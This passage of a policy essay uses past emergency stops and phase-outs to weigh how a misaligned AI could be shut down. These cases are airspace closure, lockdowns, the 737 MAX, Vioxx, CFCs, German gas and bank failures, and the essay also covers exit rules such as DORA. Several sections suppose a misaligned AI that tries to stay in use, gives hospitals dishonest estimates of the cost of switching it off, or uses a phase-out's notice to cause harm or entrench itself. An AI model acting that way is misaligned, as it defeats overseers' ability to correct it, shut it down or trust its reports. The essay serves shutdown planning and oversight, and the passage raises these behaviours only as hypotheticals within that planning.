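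Caselli, Grigoli and colleagues (2020) attribute much more to the orders. Using data from 128 countries, they estimate that a full lockdown cut people's movements by about 25% within a week, and that lockdowns and voluntary caution played roughly equal parts in the recession. Some of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. They count closed schools and workplaces as part of a full lockdown, as well as orders to stay at home. They also found that voluntary caution mattered more in rich countries, where more people could work from home or live on savings. *Economics and economists during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Bütler, 2022), a review, cites estimates that voluntary behaviour caused 50% to 90% of the initial downturn. At least half seems a reasonable estimate for rich countries.

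Governments borrowed heavily to replace lost wages and keep firms alive. People who could not work from home still bore a large share of the harm, as did schoolchildren. Reopening was uneven, and many governments had to reimpose restrictions. People also adapted. Bütler notes that Swiss people's movements fell much less in the second wave than in the first, although the second was deadlier. Looser rules and fatigue may explain some of that difference.

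### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A program called MCAS, which most pilots had never heard of, had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The FAA, which regulates aircraft safety, did not ground the MAX. It told airlines how pilots should switch off the motor that MCAS used, while Boeing worked on new software. In December an internal FAA analysis, which a congressional committee published a year later, estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

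On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The investigators' preliminary report indicates that the pilots did switch off the motor. The switch worked, but they then had to move part of the tail by turning a wheel by hand, which was too hard at the speed they were flying. They apparently turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

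On 12 March 2019, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said there was no basis for grounding the Boeing 737 MAX. He issued an emergency order grounding it the next day, after President Trump had called for one (The Regulatory Review, *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2019). By then, Canada and some 40 other countries had barred the aircraft (Miller and Gillies, 2019). Boeing also recommended suspending flights, while maintaining that the MAX was safe (AVweb, *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*).

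The FAA's grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites new evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite data showing similarities between the two crashes. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) presented the decision as a retreat after other regulators had acted. The evidence and the pressure from other regulators came at almost the same time, so it is hard to tell which was decisive. The law already let the FAA issue emergency orders that took effect immediately, so lack of authority was not the obstacle. The order allowed aircraft in the air to finish their flights, and airlines could get permission to fly empty aircraft to storage.

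Airlines could manage without the Boeing 737 MAX because only about 390 were in service worldwide. Southwest, which had the most, owned 34 in a fleet of about 750. Airlines cancelled flights and kept older aircraft for longer. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months, but before US airlines could fly the MAX again, they had to service their parked aircraft and the FAA had to approve each airline's revised pilot training. In January 2020 Boeing estimated its costs at more than $18 billion, including compensation for airlines. The grounding would probably have cost more if the pandemic had not reduced air travel in the grounding's last eight months.

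### The withdrawal of Vioxx

The US drug company Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. The VIGOR trial, with about 8,000 patients, confirmed this advantage in 2000. But 0.4% of the patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the second group. This was plausible, because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right.

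The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) negotiated with Merck over a warning that appeared on the Vioxx label in 2002. The decisive evidence came from a Merck trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Among 2,586 patients, those on Vioxx had about twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those on a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, about a week after learning this.

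Whether Merck should have acted earlier is disputed. Jüni and colleagues combined the existing trials in a 2004 *Lancet* paper and concluded that the danger had been clear by the end of 2000. Merck disagreed with their analysis. A study led by FDA scientist David Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is uncertain because it assumes that ordinary users faced the same added risk as patients in trials. The extra cases would have been hard for doctors to notice, because many people who took painkillers were old enough to be at risk of heart attacks anyway.

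Patients on Vioxx could switch to another painkiller with a new prescription, although some lost a drug that was easy on their stomachs. The substitutes also carried risks. In 2005 the maker of Bextra, a similar drug, withdrew it at the FDA's request, and the FDA asked for strong heart warnings on many related painkillers. Merck lost a product with annual sales of $2.5 billion and in 2007 agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits. Vioxx never returned to the market, although FDA advisers had voted 17 to 15 in 2005 that it could.

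### What made some stops faster than others

| | US airspace | Lockdowns | 737 MAX | Vioxx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people knew at the time of the stop | Hijackers were using airliners as weapons | A deadly virus was spreading | Two crashes looked alike | A trial showed about twice the risk |
| Who had authority | An FAA manager, who assumed it | National, state and local governments | National aviation regulators | Merck and the FDA |
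| Time from first warning to stop | Under an hour | About 7 weeks | 4½ months | 4½ years |
| Time from decisive news to stop | Minutes | About a week | 3 days | About a week |
| Substitute | Roads and railways, for some trips | Remote work, for some jobs | Other aircraft | Other painkillers |
| Cost | About $1 billion for airlines in four days | Up to half of a fall in world output of about 3% | More than $18 billion for Boeing | Sales of $2.5 billion a year, plus lawsuits |
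| Who paid | Airlines, workers and taxpayers | Taxpayers, workers, firms and pupils | Mainly Boeing and airlines | Mainly Merck |
| Restart | In stages from the next day | Uneven, with new restrictions | After 20 months | Never |

The lockdown times run from the two WHO declarations to California's order. The costs are not directly comparable because they cover different groups and periods.

These cases only partly support the idea that a stop comes quickly when deaths are visible, someone has clear authority and a substitute is available. The airspace closure was the fastest even though most long-distance travellers had no good substitute, and the Vioxx withdrawal was the slowest even though pharmacies stocked several alternatives. Clear authority did not make stops faster either. Merck could have withdrawn Vioxx on any day, whereas Sliney acted before anyone had confirmed that the decision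 was his.

Visible deaths fit the cases better, except for the Lion Air crash. It killed 189 people, the FAA could ground the MAX, and airlines had other aircraft. All three conditions were present, yet the MAX kept flying for another four and a half months. The second crash made it much harder to treat the first as an isolated accident. So people may act fast when they connect the deaths to something they can stop and expect more deaths soon otherwise. This explanation was devised to fit all four cases, so they cannot be used to test it.

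Four selected cases could not prove the original claim even if all of them fit it. All four ended in a stop, so they leave out dangerous products and practices that people never gave up, as well as phase-outs that took years. The decisive moment is also much easier to identify afterwards. In 2001, a manager at Merck did not know that a bowel trial would settle the question three years later.

The table suggests that most of the delay came before people accepted the evidence. Once they had, each stop followed within about a week, even where warnings had gone on for years. Substitutes may matter more for how long a stop can last than for how quickly it begins. Airlines could leave the MAX on the ground for 20 months, but the government began letting passenger flights resume after two days.

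### Which features an AI shutdown would share

The evidence against a misaligned AI could easily resemble the evidence against Vioxx. If the hospital's AI made slightly worse decisions about many patients, some might die unnecessarily, but no doctor could tell which ones. Only a careful comparison would reveal the harm, and the provider might both hold most of the data and have the most to lose from a shutdown. A rival model could also have the same fault, just as related painkillers carried some of the risk of Vioxx.

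An AI might also cause a disaster as visible as a plane crash. Officials could then act within hours, but the Lion Air case suggests they might treat the first disaster as an isolated failure and issue new instructions to users. They would have some reason to, since most software accidents will not be signs of misalignment.

Voluntary caution would probably help less in shutting down an AI than it did in the pandemic. Staying at home in 2020 made people safer at once, so many stopped going out before any order required it. A firm that gives up a misaligned AI while its competitors keep using it may lose business and gain little safety. Unless the AI had visibly harmed its own users, governments would therefore have to rely more on orders, and those orders would meet more resistance. But officials could enforce them through a handful of providers, which is far easier than keeping millions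 of people at home.

Restarting an AI could take much longer than reopening the airspace. Officials in 2001 could list the security measures an airport needed and check them within days. Nobody has a comparably reliable test that a model is no longer misaligned, so an investigation might last for months, as it did with the MAX. A shutdown of all advanced AI could last that long and leave people with as few substitutes as travellers had in 2001. The lockdowns came closest to this, and many governments eased them before the danger had passed.

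Some of these methods could also work for switching off AI systems. The FAA allowed individually approved flights while the airspace was closed, and a regulator could similarly let emergency departments keep using an AI under close supervision. Copying the rule that let aircraft finish their journeys would be riskier. Pilots could be trusted to land, but a misaligned AI might use the extra time to cause harm, so people would have to take over its unfinished tasks.

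The air traffic controllers who cleared the airspace had no rehearsed plan, but they had landed aircraft every working day. The hospital's younger doctors have never ranked a full waiting room of patients by urgency without AI, and would have to do it for the first time on the day of the shutdown.

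## What do CFCs and fossil fuels show about phasing out a harmful but essential technology?

The emergency stops of 2001 to 2020 left people little time to prepare. When harm builds up slowly, governments can phase out its cause over several years, which gives people time to build a substitute. They did this with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled sprays but damaged the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. They have made much slower progress with fossil fuels. Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 falls between a phase-out and an emergency stop, because the country had a few months to prepare to do without a fuel that much of its industry relied on.

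### Why fossil fuels are hard to give up

Economies that run on fossil fuels tend to keep using them even when people know about the damage and have workable alternatives. Unruh (2000) named this tendency in *Understanding carbon lock-in*. Arthur's model explains how an early lead lets one technology beat another. Unruh described the equipment, firms, rules and habits that then develop around the winning technology and make one another harder to change.

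When a government builds roads, more people drive petrol cars, and the fuel tax they pay helps to build more roads. Carmakers organise their staff around the petrol engine. General Motors, for example, split its engine development among 22 teams, each responsible for one part of the design. Most investment also goes to existing technology. US companies funded nearly 90% of their investment between 1952 and 1995 from their own cash, and most of that cash came from established products. Universities train engineers for the existing industry, while its unions and suppliers lobby for it. People choose homes and jobs that they can reach only by car. Regulators are cautious too, since an official who approves an unfamiliar kind of power station may lose their job after a blackout.

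Unruh considers carbon lock-in persistent but not permanent. In a sequel, Unruh (2002) argues that escaping it may take a push from outside.

In *Carbon Lock-In*, Seto, Davis and colleagues attribute much of the strength of carbon lock-in to expensive, long-lived infrastructure. *Assessing carbon lock-in* adds that such equipment may be costly to build but cheap to run. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on a coal plant that should last 40 years. Once it is built, the company compares only the plant's running costs with the full price of a replacement, so the plant may stay open even if nobody would build it today. A large coal plant emits roughly 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so building this one commits the world to about 200 million tonnes over 40 years unless it closes early.

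Closing it early creates a stranded asset, one that loses its value before the end of its expected life. If the government shuts the plant after 15 years, the owner still has about $1.25 billion of the original cost to recover. The workers lose their jobs, and the town loses tax revenue and perhaps its main employer. They all have strong reason to fight the closure, while the benefits are spread thinly across the planet. Governments sometimes pay to weaken this opposition. Germany's coal exit, which became law in 2020, came with up to €40 billion for the mining regions and more than €4 billion for the owners of plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal.

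Fossil fuels supplied 86% of the world's energy in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Renewables grew more than any other source that year, but the world also used record amounts of coal, oil and gas. The 86% share is a record low, as Evans and Nam (2026) note in *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new energy*, but it has fallen only about five percentage points since 1986, when it was 91%. They also warn that the figure exaggerates how much energy clean sources must supply to replace fossil fuels, because about two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels is lost as waste heat. An electric car, for instance, needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one.

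### How governments phased out CFCs

Governments adopted the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. It first required richer countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by the late 1990s. As evidence of damage grew and substitutes improved, governments brought the deadlines forward, and richer countries had to stop almost entirely by the start of 1996.

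The early targets came before industry had a substitute for every use. But with a firm date set, chemical companies could count on a market for substitutes, and DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, was among those that developed them. Electronics firms, which had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs, switched to water-based cleaners or to solder that needed no cleaning.

Three other provisions made the phase-out easier to accept:

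- Countries could ask for an exemption if a use was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers were the main example.
- Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund paid for by richer countries covered the extra cost of converting their factories.
- Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993, so staying outside the treaty became less attractive as more countries joined.

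Every country eventually ratified the Montreal Protocol. The UN Environment Programme's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) confirms that countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over Antarctica and sooner elsewhere. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the protocol is widely regarded as the most successful environmental treaty ever.

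Even this success had flaws. Some of the substitutes, called HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them too. According to WMO, 164 parties have ratified that agreement. The original treaty also leaves out ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed only about 0.5% would escape. Industrial emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026).

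CFCs were also much easier to phase out than fossil fuels. A small number of companies made most of them, several of those companies could sell the replacement, and a refrigerator with a different coolant still kept food cold. Hardly anyone had to move house, retrain or close a power station because of the switch.

### The German gas debate of 2022

Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Germany got about 55% of its gas from Russia and had no terminal where ships could unload liquefied natural gas (LNG). *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022), published on 7 March, predicted that if the Russian supply stopped, German output would be 0.5% to 3% lower over the first year than it would otherwise have been.

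Industry leaders expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, who ran the chemical company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" The fear was that losses would cascade, with a lack of gas stopping glass production, which would leave no bottles for medicine and put hospitals in trouble. Two studies, one funded by trade unions and the other by a business association, put the loss at about 12%. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it "irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models that he said did not really work, and the government kept buying Russian gas.

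Russia then made the decision itself, cutting the flow through its main pipeline to Germany to 40% of capacity in June 2022 and to nothing by the end of August. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) examined the result in *The Power of Substitution*. Moll and Schularick had co-written the March forecast, so they were partly evaluating their own work, but they published enough detail for others to check the evaluation. The table compares their figures with the March assumptions, as shares of Germany's normal gas consumption.

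| | Assumed in March 2022 | July 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian gas lost | 55% | 41% |
| Extra gas from other countries | 5% | 33% |
| Gas saved by power stations | Almost 20% | Almost none |
| Cut left for industry, homes and services | 30% | About 20% |

Germany also put extra gas equal to about 10% of its consumption into storage. The forecasters had badly underestimated imports and overestimated the savings from power stations, which burned more gas than expected because drought and faults at French nuclear reactors left Europe short of electricity. These errors partly cancelled out, but consumers still had to cut their use by less than the forecast assumed, so the winter was a milder test than it first appears.

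German output fell by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then barely grew. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals fell by almost 20%, but the rest of industry declined only slightly, so the feared cascade did not happen. The true loss is harder to measure because nobody can observe how Germany would have done with Russian gas. One estimate puts the first-year loss from the whole energy crisis at 4% of output, slightly above the forecast range but far below 12%. Output also understates the harm to consumers. Germany's spending on gas rose from about 1% to 4% of national expenditure, and much of that money went abroad.

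### Why the gas cut-off cost less than industry feared

Companies found substitutes that their leaders had overlooked or played down. Ammonia takes a lot of gas to make, so BASF made less of it at its main German site and brought in more from places such as its US plants, in effect importing gas as ammonia. Another firm switched its glass furnaces from gas to oil.

Even a little flexibility of this kind greatly reduces the output lost in a shortage. Moll and colleagues illustrate this with the kind of substitution formula used earlier to estimate the cost of losing AI. If nothing could replace gas, a 20% cut in supply would reduce output by 20%. With an elasticity of just 0.05, which is close to no substitution, output falls by 2.7%. The economy may be able to do without a particular furnace even if that furnace cannot run without gas.

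This calculation assumes that workers and machines released from one use are put to another. In a comment published with the paper by Moll and colleagues, the economist James Hamilton objected that this comes close to ruling out a recession by assumption. He agreed that the forecast had proved largely correct, but thought the main reason was that Germany did not have to adjust alone. It passed on less gas to its neighbours, and consumption fell by 18% across the European Union. Europe also outbid other buyers for shiploads of LNG, which not every country could have done at once.

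The form of the subsidies also helped. Suppose a household uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours of gas a year and the price rises from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, raising its bill from €500 to €2,500. A price cap of 12 cents would cut the bill to €1,200, but the household would then save only 12 cents for each kilowatt-hour it didn't use. Germany instead gave such a household a fixed credit of €1,040, based on its past use. This cut the bill to €1,460, and the household still saved 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it didn't use. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, considers good policy key to the outcome, because forecasts like these assume that people still face the full price.

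Moll and colleagues calculate that milder temperatures explain less than 13% of the gas Germany saved in 2022, although many people credited the mild winter. They also argue that Germany could have stopped buying Russian gas in April. It ended the winter with its storage about 65% full, and would still have had about 25% without the Russian gas it bought after March. This assumes that other suppliers would have sent just as much gas if the cut had come earlier. If Moll and colleagues are right, the government greatly overestimated Germany's dependence on Russian gas. It had taken much of its advice from the companies that had bet most heavily on that gas.

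### How far the comparison with AI holds

The people who run a service may likewise exaggerate the harm that losing their AI would do, because they know only their own part of the work or because they want to keep the AI. A hospital could send scans to radiologists abroad, much as BASF brought in ammonia, if those radiologists still read scans themselves. But it cannot bring someone from abroad in time to rank the patients in its waiting room tonight.

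Substitutes for an AI model may also be worse than those for Russian gas. Norwegian gas burns just like Russian gas, but a rival AI model needs weeks of testing and may share the fault that made the first one dangerous. A replacement can also solve the known problem and bring another, as HFCs did when they replaced CFCs to protect the ozone layer but added to the greenhouse effect.

AI is easier to phase out than fossil fuels in one respect, because withdrawing a single model strands very little equipment. Power plants last for decades, but developers replace their models within months, and a data centre that ran the old model can run the new one. Stopping all advanced AI, however, would strand the data centres and the power stations built to supply them. Their owners, lenders and host towns would have the same reasons to resist as their counterparts in a coal region.

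The comparison is weakest on the timing of the harm. Closing a coal plant a year late adds a fairly predictable amount of carbon dioxide, though the climate may react abruptly. A misaligned AI might do no visible damage for years and then a great deal in one day. Suppose its chance of causing a disaster is 1% a month when a two-year phase-out begins. The total risk over the phase-out is about 12% if the danger shrinks steadily as people use the AI less, but about 21% if the danger stays the same until the last copy is off.

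Exempting essential uses could also be riskier for AI than it was for CFCs. Asthma inhalers released so little CFC that exempting them did the ozone layer almost no harm. But a misaligned AI system could do the most harm in essential uses, such as emergency care and electricity grids. Exempting those uses might preserve most of the danger while removing the AI from offices where it was fairly harmless. The case for letting emergency departments keep a suspect AI therefore depends on whether staff can really check its work.

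Finally, coal companies try to keep people burning coal, but a misaligned AI might itself try to stay in use. During a phase-out, it would still be advising its users and writing their software. If a hospital asked such an AI how much the hospital would lose by switching it off, the answer could be less honest than the one Germany got from its chemical industry.

### When there is time for a phase-out

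A planned phase-out can allow time to develop substitutes. If a government gave hospitals five years to stop relying on an AI, it could require them to read a growing share of scans without it each year. It could also pay for training and compensate those who lose most. Companies would have a reason to build alternatives, as chemical companies did once they had a date for the end of CFCs. In an emergency stop, people can only use the staff, stocks and suppliers available that day. Germany's gas cut-off was bearable partly because it came in summer, with months left to fill the storage sites.

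A gradual phase-out makes sense only if it saves more than the expected loss from keeping the system running. Suppose an immediate stop would cost $50 billion and a two-year phase-out $10 billion, a saving of $40 billion. With a 12% chance of disaster during those two years, the phase-out is the better choice only if the disaster would cost less than about $330 billion. If the AI could kill very large numbers of people, or use the notice to make itself harder to remove, people must switch it off first and look for substitutes afterwards.

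A hospital may have only days to act once a danger in its AI comes to light, far too few to train a radiologist. Training is the slow part of a phase-out, so it has to begin while the AI still seems safe, when the hospital has the least reason to pay for the training.

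## Could an AI company become too big to fail, and what do exit rules change?

Switching off an AI model could ruin the company that sells it and disrupt its users. Governments know this problem from banking, where a bank is "too big to fail" if its collapse would hurt so many others that the government would rescue it. Expecting a rescue encourages the bank to take risks, because it keeps the profits if its bets succeed and taxpayers bear part of the loss if they don't. Lenders who expect a rescue also charge the bank less interest, which helps it grow.

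### Lehman Brothers, AIG and the reforms

In September 2008 the US government treated two failing financial companies in opposite ways within two days. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with debts of about $600 billion, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September after officials failed to find a buyer. A day later, a fund that had lent to Lehman could no longer fully repay its savers, who had considered it as safe as cash. Investors pulled hundreds of billions of dollars out of similar funds, and ordinary companies that relied on those funds for short-term loans struggled to borrow.

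On 16 September 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion in return for a government stake of almost 80%. AIG had promised to compensate banks around the world if their mortgage investments lost value, so its failure would have removed that protection just when the banks needed it. The government eventually committed about $182 billion, which it recovered with a profit.

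Regulators then tried to make such rescues unnecessary. Every year the Financial Stability Board, an international body, publishes a list of about 30 banks whose failure would threaten the world's financial system. These banks must have extra capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses first) equal to 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. Each bank also needs a plan for an orderly failure, in which the authorities would keep payments and deposits working while shareholders and some lenders take the losses.

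Credit Suisse had such a plan when it ran into trouble in March 2023, but the Swiss authorities didn't use it because they feared following it would set off a wider crisis. Instead, they arranged a takeover by UBS over a weekend, with state guarantees. Investors still lost heavily, so the reforms achieved something. But officials may distrust even an approved plan if nobody has carried one out on that scale.

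### Which AI companies would count as systemic?

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores banks on five equally weighted criteria: size, interconnection, lack of substitutes, complexity and cross-border activity. It does not score AI companies, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| Criterion | Model providers | Cloud companies | Chip suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
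| Size | Large and growing fast | Very large, with much business besides AI | Very large |
| Interconnection | One model can be part of many products | They host AI models as well as banks' and hospitals' data | They supply nearly every provider |
| Lack of substitutes | Moderate, as rivals can do most tasks | High, as few have enough capacity | Very high for the most advanced chips |
| Complexity | High | High | High, with suppliers in many countries |
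| Cross-border reach | Worldwide | Worldwide | Worldwide |

Size is the easiest criterion to misread. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in late 2025 (Leicht, *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*) to $852 billion in August 2026 (Tiarsmith, 2026, *What Happens If OpenAI Dies?*). The later figure is more than the $600 billion Lehman owed, but a valuation is what investors think a company is worth, not a debt to other people. If it fell to zero, shareholders would lose their money, but the company's customers and lenders would not automatically lose theirs.

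Debt would make an AI company more like a bank. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote to MPs in April that most of the money for AI infrastructure had so far come from large technology companies' own cash and from investors buying shares, but that borrowing was growing quickly. AI companies have also committed to buying very large amounts from one another. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put its data-centre commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. If OpenAI stopped paying, companies that had borrowed to build those data centres would be in trouble too.

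A lack of substitutes affects a shutdown differently at each level of the AI supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and no other manufacturer could replace it soon. If TSMC stopped production, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and a hospital might notice nothing for months. A chip supplier can therefore be vital to the AI industry without making it much harder to switch off a particular model. A cloud company's failure would stop many models at once and cut customers off from the records and older software they would need as a fallback.

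If the US government rescued an AI company with customers abroad, it might put American customers first, just as Iceland's government protected deposits at home when the country's banks collapsed in 2008. The British and Dutch governments compensated their own citizens who had saved with an Icelandic bank online. After foreigners lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a researcher in Brussels said that other countries could be in "an extremely vulnerable position" if cut off from advanced AI (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

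A supplier needs more than a large market share to be systemic. The Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) also considers how much its services matter to the financial system. A company that wrote half of all banks' marketing emails would matter less than one that ran 5% of their payments. On these criteria, the big cloud companies are the closest match to the listed banks, and model providers seem to be moving in that direction. Breeden wrote that financial firms did not yet appear to use advanced AI in ways that created systemic risk, but that this could change rapidly.

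### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that she expected a federal "backstop" to help finance the company's data centres. In a podcast the same day, Altman said that "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort", according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*. Many people took the two remarks together as a request for a guarantee against failure.

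Both soon qualified what they had said. Friar called her wording clumsy. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that he had been talking about disasters such as a huge AI-assisted cyberattack. He also said that if OpenAI failed, other companies would continue to serve customers. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made the same argument when he ruled out a bailout, saying that the United States had at least five leading developers and that others would replace any that failed. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) cites unnamed officials who said a backstop was not under consideration.

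Senator Elizabeth Warren compared OpenAI to companies that take on debt, make risky bets and then demand a bailout, in a letter summarised in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025). She suspected that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the state would have no choice but to rescue it. Eleven days before her letter, Albergotti (2025) had argued in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* that technology companies are not like banks and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley.

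Albergotti is right about most technology companies, and Sacks's argument works if a single developer fails because of its own mistakes. It works less well if investors lose faith in all AI companies at once, because rivals would then be short of money just when OpenAI's customers needed them. Officials' denials are also weak evidence of what they would do in a crisis, because a rescue is easy to rule out in advance but would be very hard to refuse while hospitals and banks were losing service.

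Sherer (2026), in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urged policymakers to prepare to resist demands for a rescue. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, urged Democrats to reject one. Their campaign group, the Revolving Door Project, repeated the call that November in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). There was also opposition on the right. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, reported that President Trump was by then considering government stakes in AI companies. Kyrylenko objected that these would concentrate more power in Washington.

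A government stake could also make a shutdown harder. If the state owned 10% of a company worth $852 billion, and a shutdown order halved the company's value, the state would lose about $43 billion. That loss may be small compared with the damage from a disaster, but it would appear in the government's accounts at once, even if the disaster would never have happened.

### Saving the company without saving the model

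A company's bankruptcy and the shutdown of its model are separate events, and either can happen without the other.

| | Model stays on | Model goes off |
|---|---|---|
| Company survives | Normal business, or a rescue that keeps a dangerous model running | Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
| Company fails | A buyer or a court-appointed manager keeps it running | Customers lose it, perhaps with little notice |

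Bankrupt companies often keep operating, as several large US airlines did in the 2000s. A bankrupt AI provider could keep operating only as long as somebody paid for its electricity, its staff and any computers it rented. When the British data-centre company 2e2 collapsed in early 2013, its administrators asked customers for nearly £1 million to keep the machines running while they recovered their data.

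A government that feared for the economy could rescue an AI provider because of the money the company owes or has promised to spend, as with AIG's promises to banks, or because customers rely on the work its model does. The government could cover the company's financial commitments without keeping the model running at all. Maintaining service for customers would take a working model, but an older one might be enough, or the government could pay for capacity at a rival.

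Suppose a provider earns $3 billion a month and spends all of it. A model that brings in $2 billion of that income turns out to be misaligned. Switching it off saves $500 million a month in computing, so the company loses $1.5 billion a month. If it has $9 billion in cash, it will run out in six months. Its directors and lenders have a strong reason to play down the evidence. A government that depended on the company's other services might also hesitate.

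The government could instead lend the company $1.5 billion a month on condition that the model stays off. The company could then survive without running a dangerous model. But providers that expected such loans would have less reason to test their models carefully, just as banks that expect bailouts have less reason to avoid risk. Bank regulators address this problem by making shareholders take the first losses. The government could do the same here by taking over the company's shares in return for the loans and selling them later.

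Authorities handling a failed bank can move its vital business into a temporary company over a weekend, as US regulators did with Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. To do the same with an AI provider, they would need access to its models, the staff who run them, enough cash for some months and a cloud company willing to continue the contract. They would also need to know which older model was safe to offer in the meantime. Banks write plans that answer such questions in advance, but AI developers have no general duty to do so.

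### Exit rules in the EU and UK

Financial regulators have begun to deal with the loss of a supplier's service through separate rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial companies. Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, gives an idea of why the EU wanted it. Three of its articles bear directly on dependence:

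- Article 28 requires an exit plan for any technology service that supports an important function. The company must identify alternatives, and it must be able to leave without interrupting its business or harming its clients. It must also test the plan "sufficiently" and review it periodically.
- Article 29 requires the company to check, before signing such a contract, whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already relies too much on that supplier or on others closely connected to it.
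- Article 31 lets European supervisors designate a supplier as critical. They consider how a failure would affect the financial system, how important the supplier's customers are, how far they rely on it for important functions, and how easily they could replace it.

Once a supplier is designated as critical, supervisors can inspect it, demand information and make recommendations. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend their use of the supplier's service, but they must consider whether this would disrupt the banks.

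Europe's financial supervisors published their first list of critical technology suppliers, naming 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. They drew on the registers of technology contracts that financial companies must keep (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The list includes cloud and data-centre companies, network operators and makers of financial software (Morgan Lewis, *DORA*, 2025). Listing a supplier may not give Europe much control over it. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how far the supervisors could influence US cloud companies.

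Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties, under which the Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The first four designations, which cover the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) describes these five as the second group in a rolling programme.

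The Bank of England (2024) expects critical suppliers to show on request that they are financially viable, though it does not impose bank-style capital requirements on them. It also expects them to have measures ready in case a service ends unexpectedly, including through insolvency. An AI developer designated as a critical supplier would therefore have to plan for all its financial customers losing its service, which goes further than asking each bank to plan for itself.

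Neither list yet includes a dedicated AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, are on both lists, but British oversight covers only particular services, which need not include those models. MPs on the Treasury Committee asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, it has done so only for cloud providers.

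Europe may be the first to supervise AI developers directly. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). One official said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but the officials announced no designation or timetable. The companies' interest is understandable, since oversight would reassure banks considering buying from them. Investors might also take designation as a sign that the government would not let the company fail, a known drawback of official lists of important banks.

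Waiting until an AI developer clearly meets the criteria makes it harder to act, because many banks will by then have built their work around its models. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before its effects are known.

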